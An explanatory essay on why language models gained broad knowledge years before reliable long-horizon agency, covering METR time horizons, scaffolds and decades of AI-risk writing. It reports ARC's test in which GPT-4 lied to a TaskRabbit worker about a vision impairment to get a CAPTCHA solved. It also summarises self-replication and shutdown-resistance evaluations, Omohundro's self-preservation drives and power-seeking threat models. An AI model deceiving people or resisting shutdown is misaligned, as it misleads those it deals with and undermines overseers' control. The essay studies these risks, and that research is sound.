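# Broad knowledge before reliable long-horizon agency in language models

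## Knowledge, agency and the gap between them

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of writing. By the early 2020s they had learned a great deal this way and could answer exam questions in law and biology, explain computer code and hold a fluent conversation. For years afterwards they remained poor at work that takes a person an afternoon or a week, in which each step depends on earlier ones and something usually goes wrong. AI safety researchers care about this gap because many accounts of how an AI system could do serious harm assume that it both knows a lot and can act on that knowledge for a long time without help.

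### GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on many exams written for people. On a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. OpenAI placed that at about the 90th percentile of test takers, compared with about the 10th for the earlier GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also reached roughly the 88th percentile on the law school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, it answered 86.4% correctly. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. The model had seen a minority of the questions during training, so OpenAI also ran each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

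The bar exam result, the most famous of these, is weaker than it looks. According to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, GPT-4 reaches the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the exam in February, most of whom had already failed it in July. Among first-time takers, it ranks at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it ranks between the 45th and 48th percentiles overall and at the 15th on the essays. Its score still meets the most common pass mark, 270.

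METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in January 2026 that the original GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. By this estimate, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but would fail more than half the time at a programming task that takes a professional ten minutes.

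The estimate of GPT-4's time horizon is imprecise. METR's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and its older set of tasks gave 5.4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. GPT-4's estimate falls within that range, so it supports little more than the claim that the horizon is a matter of minutes and well short of an hour. An error in the statistical model, which METR (2026) fixed in March of that year, matters less here because the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less.

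The results being compared also cover different subjects, with law and biology on one side and programming on the other. GPT-4 was weak at programming compared with its other results. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode and ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. These are short puzzles, so failing them is little evidence about long tasks. Some of GPT-4's short horizon may therefore reflect missing programming ability, and the comparison with the bar exam exaggerates the gap somewhat. However, other tests of GPT-4 in 2023, including one that OpenAI arranged before the release, also suggest a short horizon, as METR's number does.

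### Knowledge, long tasks and recovery from error

Knowledge is what a model can state, explain or answer correctly when asked, without having to act over many steps. It includes much that people would call skill, such as drafting a letter or writing a ten-line function. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over hours or days, while noticing and fixing errors.

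Dependence between steps is much of what makes a task long-horizon. The bar exam takes a human candidate two days, but passing it did not give GPT-4 a two-day time horizon, because the exam is a series of separate questions and a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same point with a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which do not add up to a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could each take one. METR's model case of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

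Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the program runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success "half the time" is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, tasks of about its own horizon, the model always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

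Error recovery means noticing, without being told, that an earlier step was wrong or that the world has since changed, then correcting the step and whatever depended on it. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it could be confidently wrong and did not take care to double-check its work when a mistake was likely. Yet the same document shows that, on a sample of MMLU questions, GPT-4's confidence after its initial training closely matched its accuracy. At that stage, at least, the model had usable information about which of its answers were doubtful. That information is a form of knowledge, but error recovery also requires stopping to check the doubtful answers, which is part of agency.

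### Two senses of agency

"Agency" can mean the ability to finish long tasks, or it can mean having goals of one's own and pursuing them whether or not anyone asked. A builder can use the first kind to renovate a kitchen exactly as the client requested without caring about the kitchen. A two-year-old has plenty of the second kind but can't yet complete a long task.

OpenAI's 2023 definition of "agentic" covered both systems that do long-term planning and focus on measurable objectives and systems that accomplish goals "which may not have been concretely specified". The quoted phrase could equally describe a capable assistant filling in the details of a vague request or a system that has taken up an aim nobody gave it.

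Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, to test whether the model could make money, copy itself to new servers and make itself harder to shut down. In one episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, to get help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors). The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The deception served a task that ARC had set, so although the episode became well known as a sign of scheming, it is weak evidence that the model had goals of its own. It is still worrying that the model deceived someone to complete the task.

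The two senses of agency lead to different dangers. A system with the skill but no goals of its own does harm when somebody directs it to, or when it carries out a badly framed instruction too well. A system with its own goals could work against the people who built it. Time horizons measure only the skill, because every METR task specifies the goal in advance. A rising horizon is therefore not direct evidence that models have goals of their own. Whether the skill tends to produce such goals is a separate dispute.

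### What training and scaffolds contribute

Pretraining, one of three ingredients in a working agent, trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, because a model predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment better if it has learned some chemistry or law. OpenAI checked this by comparing GPT-4 before and after its later training. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

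Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions instead of having it copy text. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's replies and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. This made the model more useful and easier to control, but it weakened the match between confidence and accuracy described above. Rewarding replies that people like also does not directly train a model to finish projects. Developers later rewarded results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because results there can be checked. It is harder to apply where success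 is vague or slow to appear.

A model after both kinds of training still only produces text. The scaffold is the program around it that runs it in a loop and supplies tools and memory. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command or searching the web. The model writes its next action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes again. An agent is a language model that chooses actions and sees their results in such a loop without a person directing each step. The scaffold has to supply memory because GPT-4 did not learn from experience and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anything outside that limit was lost unless the scaffold had stored it.

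ARC tested GPT-4 with a scaffold of this kind, which let the model run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server and running a phishing attack on a particular person. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have the final version, which could handle longer text and was better at solving problems. Even so, the test showed that a simple loop was not enough to make GPT-4 act reliably on what it knew.

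A better scaffold can help a little. METR ran several models on the same tasks under two scaffolds and measured a horizon for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 minutes with the other. The difference was proportionally smaller for most of the other models, and the same scaffold did not always do better. These differences are small compared with the later increase from minutes to hours, so most of that increase must have come from something other than the choice between two competent scaffolds.

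### A conference in three days

Suppose someone has from Monday to Wednesday to organise a one-day conference for eighty people in June, and gives the job to an AI assistant. Much of the work needs only knowledge. The assistant can write a checklist, draft the invitation, propose a timetable and a budget, and explain the cancellation clause in a typical venue contract. Each of these tasks can be handled as a question with an answer, and GPT-4 was good at such questions.

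The rest of the job is different. On Monday morning the assistant writes to three venues and to the speaker it most wants. While it waits for replies, it has to keep track of who has received which message and what depends on each reply. In the afternoon one venue offers a hall for June 11 and will hold it until noon on Tuesday, but the speaker has not replied. Somebody has to remember that deadline and follow up with the speaker before it passes.

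On Tuesday at eleven the speaker accepts, but only for June 12. The venue is free that day, but only in a smaller room that seats sixty. The catering quote, the budget and the invitation list all assumed eighty, so all three are now wrong, though nobody has told the assistant. On Wednesday the venue sends its contract, which is dated June 11. If the assistant signs and files it, nobody will notice the mistake until the speaker arrives to find the building locked. To recover, the assistant must compare the contract with Tuesday's email, get the contract corrected and write again to everyone who was given the wrong date.

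Comparing two dates is far easier than anything on the bar exam, and GPT-4 would have done it correctly if somebody had given it the two documents and asked whether they were consistent. In the three-day job, nobody asks, so the assistant has to think of the question itself, at the right moment, based on something it read the day before.

Organising the conference is in some ways harder than the tasks behind METR's numbers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin discusses differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work. METR's tasks involve no other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few punish mistakes. A conference organiser has a budget, must work around a speaker's schedule, and cannot unsend an email to eighty people. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces shift as people work,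 and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A model with a three-day horizon on METR's software tasks might therefore still organise a conference badly.

### Time for safety, or a delay

The gap has since narrowed a good deal. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For roughly three years, then, models' knowledge far exceeded what they could reliably carry out. The question is whether that gap gave people time to make AI safer or only delayed the danger.

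The hopeful view is that people got to study systems with broad knowledge while they were still too clumsy to do much damage on their own. For example, ARC could test GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself across the internet when the model did not have that ability. This period counts as time gained only if people used it and what they learned from clumsy models still holds for capable ones.

The less hopeful answer is that models kept accumulating knowledge during the gap. On this view the gap created an overhang, meaning unused ability that could take effect quickly once a missing component is added. That component could also be an operator, a person who uses a model's knowledge and supplies the planning, persistence and action that the model lacks. In another of OpenAI's tests before the release, a tester acted as an operator by connecting GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature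 and supplier catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester found similar compounds that were for sale, then ordered one and received it at home. OpenAI noted that the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. If operators could do serious harm with what models knew in 2023, the gap protected people only from models acting alone.

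## 1965 to 2021: what writings on AI risk expected

When OpenAI released GPT-4, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers had been writing for almost sixty years about machines that might outthink people and escape their control. A common criticism of these writings is that they assumed knowledge and agency would rise together, so that a machine that knew as much as an expert in every field could also pursue a goal for as long as an expert can. If the criticism is right, language models contradict an assumption behind much of the case for worrying about AI, because they gained broad knowledge before they could reliably carry out long tasks.

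The criticism can mean three things. Writers may have defined intelligence as success at reaching goals, so that a machine with only knowledge would not count as very intelligent. They may have forecast that the first powerful machines would be agents. Or they may have argued only about what agents would do if people built them, without saying when. The gap between broad knowledge and reliable agency can prove the forecast wrong but not the definition, although a definition can lead people to overlook a possibility. The argument about agents does not apply to machines without agency, but it will apply once agents work.

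### Definitions of intelligence that include goals

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had looked for what existing definitions have in common, examining more than 70 of them according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). They included goals because, they argued, an agent's intelligence "would have no observable consequences" without an objective.

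Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, with the rewards in each scaled so that the total stays finite. A program that plays only chess scores badly because it fails nearly everywhere else.

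Legg and Hutter's formula would give an intermediate score to a model with broad knowledge and little persistence. The model would collect reward in environments that reward answering a question, and lose it wherever reward depends on a long chain of actions. Because the formula combines knowledge and agency into one number, the score alone would not show the gap between them. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to cover "disembodied systems" too, including chat-bots and prediction algorithms. They therefore allowed for knowledge without agency, though they made no forecast either way.

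Legg and Hutter's choice of reward contains an assumption about which abilities come first. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so experimenters guide it with food. Legg and Hutter thought that testers of machines would face the same difficulty, because they could not assume that a machine would understand language well enough to follow commands. Language models acquired these abilities in the opposite order. GPT-4 could understand a description of almost any task, but it could not complete most of the long ones.

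Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, included goals in his definition of AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevent it. His opening example is a chess-playing robot, which would tend to resist being switched off even without hostility toward anyone, because it could then win no more games.

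Omohundro wrote in his introduction that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to say that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to that sentence in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He reported that people often sent him to Omohundro's paper for an argument that advanced AI would have goals, but that the paper assumed this.

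Karnofsky's objection is fair as a criticism of people who used the paper that way. It is weaker as a criticism of the paper itself, whose argument applies only if a system has goals. A program that only answers exam questions falls outside Omohundro's definition, so his argument neither accounts for a period of knowledge without agency nor is refuted by one.

### Forecasts of the first powerful machines

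The British mathematician I. J. Good made the earliest of the well-known forecasts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964), published in 1965, he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine before 2000.

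This definition doesn't require the machine to act in the world. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Here the machine gives advice and people act on it. Good did consider a machine with wishes of its own, from a science fiction story in which it refuses to design a successor because it would lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

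Good also expected a stage before ultraintelligence in which people and machines would do the best intellectual work together. This resembles a language model working with an operator, except that Good expected the machine to contribute fast, accurate routine calculation and the person to contribute imagination. By 2023 the machine was contributing knowledge and fluent prose, while the person kept track of what had happened the day before.

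Good distinguished storing knowledge from using it. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the 1960s could already store that many. The hard part was recalling the right one. He also noted that a chess program could beat a grandmaster with a trap stored in its memory, which he called a "hollow victory". To prevent this, he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that memorised openings would be useless. OpenAI later had the same worry about GPT-4, which might have memorised answers to the exams it was tested on.

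Good was half right about how a machine would learn. He expected a large artificial neural network that a teacher would train by reward and punishment, much like a child. He thought its education would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activity is concrete. A machine that learned partly through action would have some practice at acting by the time it knew a lot. Pretraining lets a model learn from text alone, so it can know a lot without that practice.

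Good also expected machines to stay at ordinary human level only briefly, since he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only about twice as much. He allowed for knowledge without agency and came close to describing human operators, but he did not foresee that persistence would be the missing ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI, left much less room for broad knowledge to come before reliable agency. In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of all possible minds, although people think of them as far apart. An AI could therefore pass from below the village idiot to above Einstein very quickly. This argument works only if minds differ mainly along a single scale.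 GPT-4 did well on exams but had a short time horizon, so it has no single position on such a scale.

In another piece from 2008, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky responded to the suggestion that people could build an AI that only answers questions and has no goals. Karnofsky quotes him as replying that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky argued that to give superintelligent answers, a machine has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its observations, choose one answer from an enormous number of possible ones, and improve its own code. Each of these is a search for something rare, and he thought a system able to do all of them would already be pursuing goals.

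This is the strongest version of the claim that knowledge and agency rise together, because it gives a mechanism. Language models gained broad knowledge without much of that mechanism. OpenAI chose the text and the training method for GPT-4, so the model did not plan its own learning. The search that Yudkowsky described did take place, but mostly during pretraining, before anyone asked the model a question.

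Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligent answers, however, which GPT-4 did not give. His argument may still hold for discoveries that nobody has yet written down, and his colleague Nate Soares later defended a version of it against the objection that language models are a counterexample. In his 2008 writings, Yudkowsky ruled out a superintelligence with knowledge but no agency, and he barely discussed less capable systems.

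The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to making a forecast that the gap could test. Early in *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult does would probably either have a machine that could do everything else people can do or be a very short step away from one. GPT-4 is a hard case for this forecast because its exam results make it difficult to deny, without redefining understanding, that it understood language that well. If it did, the remaining step took years.

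Bostrom later imagined a machine that reads with the comprehension of a ten-year-old but at computer speed. At first it knows little, but its speed and memory make up for this, so it is roughly as good as a person at general problem solving. Within a few weeks it has read the whole Library of Congress, and Bostrom counted it as at least weakly superintelligent by then. In this story the machine has general ability first and then easily acquires the knowledge it lacks. Language models instead did the reading first, during pretraining, and still lacked the ability to solve long problems afterward.

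Elsewhere in the book Bostrom was more open. One chapter compares four kinds of system that people might choose to build:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has a broad, lasting mandate and acts on it without further orders.
- A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals.

In an early description of danger from operators, Bostrom noted that an oracle could give enormous power to whoever controlled it, even if the oracle itself never acted. He was less confident in the safety of tools than their supporters were, because a program that searches widely enough for a solution may find one that nobody intended. His example was an experiment in which a program evolved circuits to produce a regular electrical signal. The circuit it found worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from nearby computers.

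These four types allow for a machine that knows a great deal and does not act, but only as a design choice. Bostrom's oracle is superintelligent and could act very effectively if released. He hardly allowed for a machine that had an oracle's knowledge but would act incompetently if given the chance.

### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky made the most direct challenge to the picture of AI as an agent when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. His model for advanced AI was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and traffic and shows the user the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps doesn't want the user to arrive anywhere, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.

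According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can leave out the instruction to act. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people in all areas. In his view, a very capable tool could even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

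He had heard three replies and answered each:

- *A self-improving AI would have to be an agent.* Karnofsky doubted that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code. Even if it did, people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end.
- *A tool would have to act in order to gather data.* It could treat its data as fixed, he answered, and recommend what to collect next. People could let it collect more on its own in areas where its recommendations had proved sound.
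- *People would build agents anyway in a race for power.* Karnofsky did not rule this out. But someone reckless enough to do it would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theories of safe design, so the remedy would be security against such people.

Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI), read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and said that some of the complaints were correct. He listed the complaint about tools among those that were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". This is good evidence that the institute had assumed, in its public arguments about AI danger, that agency comes with advanced AI.

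In a long reply later in 2012, Yudkowsky accepted that a system that only proposes plans might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was obviously safe or simple. Google Maps can score any route exactly, but a machine that plans for the real world cannot check every possible action, so it needs shortcuts for deciding which to consider. It also needs a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to explain its plan. Karnofsky had described these parts in English without saying how any of them would work.

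Yudkowsky worried most about how a machine would explain its recommendations. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a search through billions of positions. People may be unable to check a machine's claim that a stretch of DNA would cure cancer. Programmers could design the machine to favor plans that people understand and predictions that come true, but this can also go wrong.

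In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The machine doesn't need to do anything in this example except give an answer.

He also challenged Karnofsky's claim that software normally gives advice. Computers move data around their own memory without human input, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots weld, and trading programs buy and sell far faster than a person could approve each order. The programs people notice are the ones that involve them. Yudkowsky argued that how far to involve a person depends on how much their advice helps and how much harm the delay does.

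One of Yudkowsky's examples is the proof that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, which took about thirty years of work, much of it spent inventing and running new programs. No human brain can find such short solutions unaided. Yudkowsky said that a machine would have to do original research and write its own code to do better than people at problems like this. Reciting the result today requires only knowledge, but getting it the first time required a long project with many failures. His argument that powerful thinking involves something like agency is much stronger for the project than for the recitation, and GPT-4's exams tested almost only recitation and short reasoning.

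The independent writer Gwern Branwen made an economic version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that companies will prefer agents even if tools are safer, because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. He expected firms that remove the person to outcompete those that do not, with an advantage that grows as the machine gets faster.

Gwern added that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to look something up and how to redesign parts of itself. The methods used to train a program to move a robot arm can also train it to make these choices. Keeping a machine passive would therefore make it less intelligent and so less useful.

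This implies that tools come first and competition then turns them into agents, which fits the early 2020s better than Bostrom's story of the Library of Congress. Gwern allowed for a gap between tools and agents and explained why people would try to close it. But knowing why people would build agents isn't enough to predict how long it will take to make them work. Developers who wanted reliable agents in 2023 did not get them by removing the person from the loop.

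Karnofsky came closer than Yudkowsky to predicting what GPT-4 would be like. A system that answers questions in dozens of fields and waits for the next one is roughly what he described as the default. But he was wrong about what it would take to turn that system into an agent. He treated the calculation as the difficult step and the action as a single further instruction. GPT-4 with a loop that executed its suggestions was an agent in his sense, but it worked poorly. Yudkowsky and Gwern mostly shared his assumption, since they disputed whether people could or would leave out the action. None of them expected that people would add it and find that the agent lost track of what it was doing.

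### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest forecast of AI capability without a single agent. He observed that earlier studies usually imagined an AI that "plays the role of a mind in a rational utility-directed agent". Such an agent chooses whatever scores highest by a fixed measure of value. Drexler said this picture came from an idealised model of human decision makers, and he proposed starting instead from how people actually develop AI.

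Drexler expected developers to keep building systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part, until these services covered every task people wanted done, including developing new services. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. AI research would then speed itself up, as Good had predicted, but without any single machine that rewrote itself or had plans for the world. People would combine services for large projects, and each service would finish its part and stop. People could also build agents, but these would be one product among many.

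Drexler also argued that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow job. A good translator has to know about law to translate a contract and about medicine to translate a case report, so the best translation service would need very broad knowledge of the world, but it would still only translate. Drexler foresaw knowledge without agency more clearly than the other writers discussed here, and he did so a year before GPT-3, the language model that led many people to make new forecasts.

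Drexler's forecast differs from what happened in two ways. First, he expected many specialised systems, but companies built a few general models and used each one for translation, law and programming. A general model is easier to turn into an agent than a collection of separate services, because it already has some skill at every part of the job. Second, he expected the services to be good at large tasks when people combined them, and he attributed the absence of a unified agent to the way engineers divide up work. In 2023, when people tried to have copies of one model divide up a long task, the copies often failed to finish it.

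### Carlsmith's separate conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the main statements of the danger, no longer treated intelligence as a single thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His argument concerns systems with three separate properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what the system would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

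A language model that can explain how a government falls or how a company loses control of its servers has much of the knowledge required for what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. If it only answers questions, it doesn't plan in his sense, so his argument does not yet apply to it.

Carlsmith then estimated an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, if such systems were possible and affordable by 2070. His reasons were that agents are useful, that the easiest ways of building capable systems may produce agents, and that planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication. The remaining 20% covers futures in which something like Drexler's services is enough. He put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%.

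Carlsmith allowed for a period of knowledge without agency and provided terms to describe one, but he did not forecast it, since the three properties could arrive in any order or all at once. He did not list reliability as a separate property. A scaffold that has GPT-4 write a plan and execute it step by step meets most of his description of agentic planning, even if the agent abandons the plan after an hour. The ability to finish a plan falls under advanced capability, along with research, strategy and persuasion. His argument is general enough that he did not need to treat endurance separately.

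## 2020 to 2022: language models gain knowledge, and forecasts of agency

When Carlsmith separated capability from planning in 2021, OpenAI had already built a model with broad knowledge and almost no ability to carry out a plan. That model, GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could answer trivia questions and translate French, but it only continued the text it was given. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (2020) and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk (2021), took GPT-3 into account in their forecasts. Unlike most earlier writers, both expected models to do useful short tasks well before they could manage long ones.

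### How GPT-3 learned facts

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each training step, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model can better continue a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is" if its parameters somehow hold the word "Canberra", so the adjustments store facts along with grammar and style.

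*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this knowledge with "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer without looking anything up. On the TriviaQA question set, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no worked examples in its input, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with many. The one-example score matched that of a system that could search 21 million documents. T5, an earlier language model with extra training on question answering, had reached 50.1%, or 60.5% in its best version. GPT-3's scores rose smoothly across eight versions of increasing size, which suggests that larger models learned more facts from the same training text.

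GPT-3 did worse on two other question sets. On Natural Questions, which tests finer detail, it scored 29.9% with worked examples and 14.6% without them, against 36.6% for the best T5. Worked examples mostly show what kind of answer is wanted and supply few of the facts needed for other questions, so GPT-3 probably held a good deal of knowledge that it did not show when given only the question.

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3's web training data contained most of TriviaQA's test questions and answers. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA would still mean something, since people also learn trivia by reading the answers, but a model that memorised the exact pairs might fail when someone words the question differently. Models have improved a lot since, as GPT-4's exam results showed less than three years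 later.

### A predictor that can imitate an agent

The same training gave GPT-3 no goal that lasted from one text to the next. It scored each prediction against the next token in the document, and nothing that happened after someone read the output affected the score. GPT-3 would continue an angry complaint to an airline by complaining further, and the airline's refusal by arguing for the airline, so the aim it wrote toward changed with the text. It could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about three pages, so the beginning of any longer plan would no longer be in its input.

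Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is the best-known description of this behaviour. In it, janus argued that GPT does not seem to be an agent overall, but that the right text can make it behave as if it had a goal. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a rolling rock and a person with a plan but have no plan themselves. In the same way, janus argued, the model is a simulator that can produce a schemer, a saint or a weather report without being any of them.

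The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the essay using three types that Bostrom had compared: agents, genies and oracles. Writers in the 2010s argued over which would be safest, and janus argued that GPT is none of these. It can play an oracle in one conversation and an agent in the next.

janus attached a condition: the description holds only if training really produced a model that predicts text, and not one that has picked up some other aim along the way. It also describes pretraining. Reinforcement learning does reward outcomes, so a model that has had a lot of it may no longer fit.

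*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* raises another objection about prediction itself, which is that a model's output can affect the text that later models learn from. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and users repeat it in papers and blogs. The next round of training then strengthens whatever produced the explanation. Over many rounds, this could favour models that make the world's writing more like their own, even though nobody rewarded them for influence. But this feedback takes months and passes from one model to the next, so while it might explain how a predictor comes to influence the world, it would not teach a model to spot an error during a task, such as a wrong date in a contract.

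Imitating an agent is also different from doing the agent's job. A simulator can write a convincing diary of a polar explorer, but it was trained only to make the next entry plausible. To get work done, someone has to connect the character's words to real tools, and then the words have to be correct as well as plausible.

### Cotra and the cost of slow feedback

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation required by comparing AI with biology, mainly with the human brain. For the comparisons she trusted most, the formula was:

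training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, for a model that reads). P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how much more data larger models need.

H is the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes it as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives this feedback almost at once, but if the task is to run a company, it may take a year to learn whether a change in how the model negotiates was an improvement. In Cotra's formula, the model needs a fixed number of these rounds of feedback, K × P^α, and has to run for the full length of each one, so a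 horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much computation.

Cotra's estimate for a video-game player shows how quickly this adds up. She wanted a model that could master an unfamiliar game as fast as a person can, and assumed a horizon of one hour. For a model with about 3 billion parameters, the formula gives roughly 65 billion lessons and a bill of $200 million. She also divided possible horizons into three ranges. If only the horizon changes, the middle of each range gives these costs:

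| Range | Middle value | Cost of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $2 million |
| Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | $2 billion |
| Long: 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $2 trillion |

Cotra's effective horizon length is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon. Cotra's term describes how long it takes to get feedback during training, while METR's describes the length of tasks the finished model can complete. A model might learn to do long tasks from quick feedback, but Cotra was unsure how often that would work.

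Her case for long feedback started from how slowly models learn. GPT-3 had been trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution had produced that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take a similar time to tell which of two models was the better learner.

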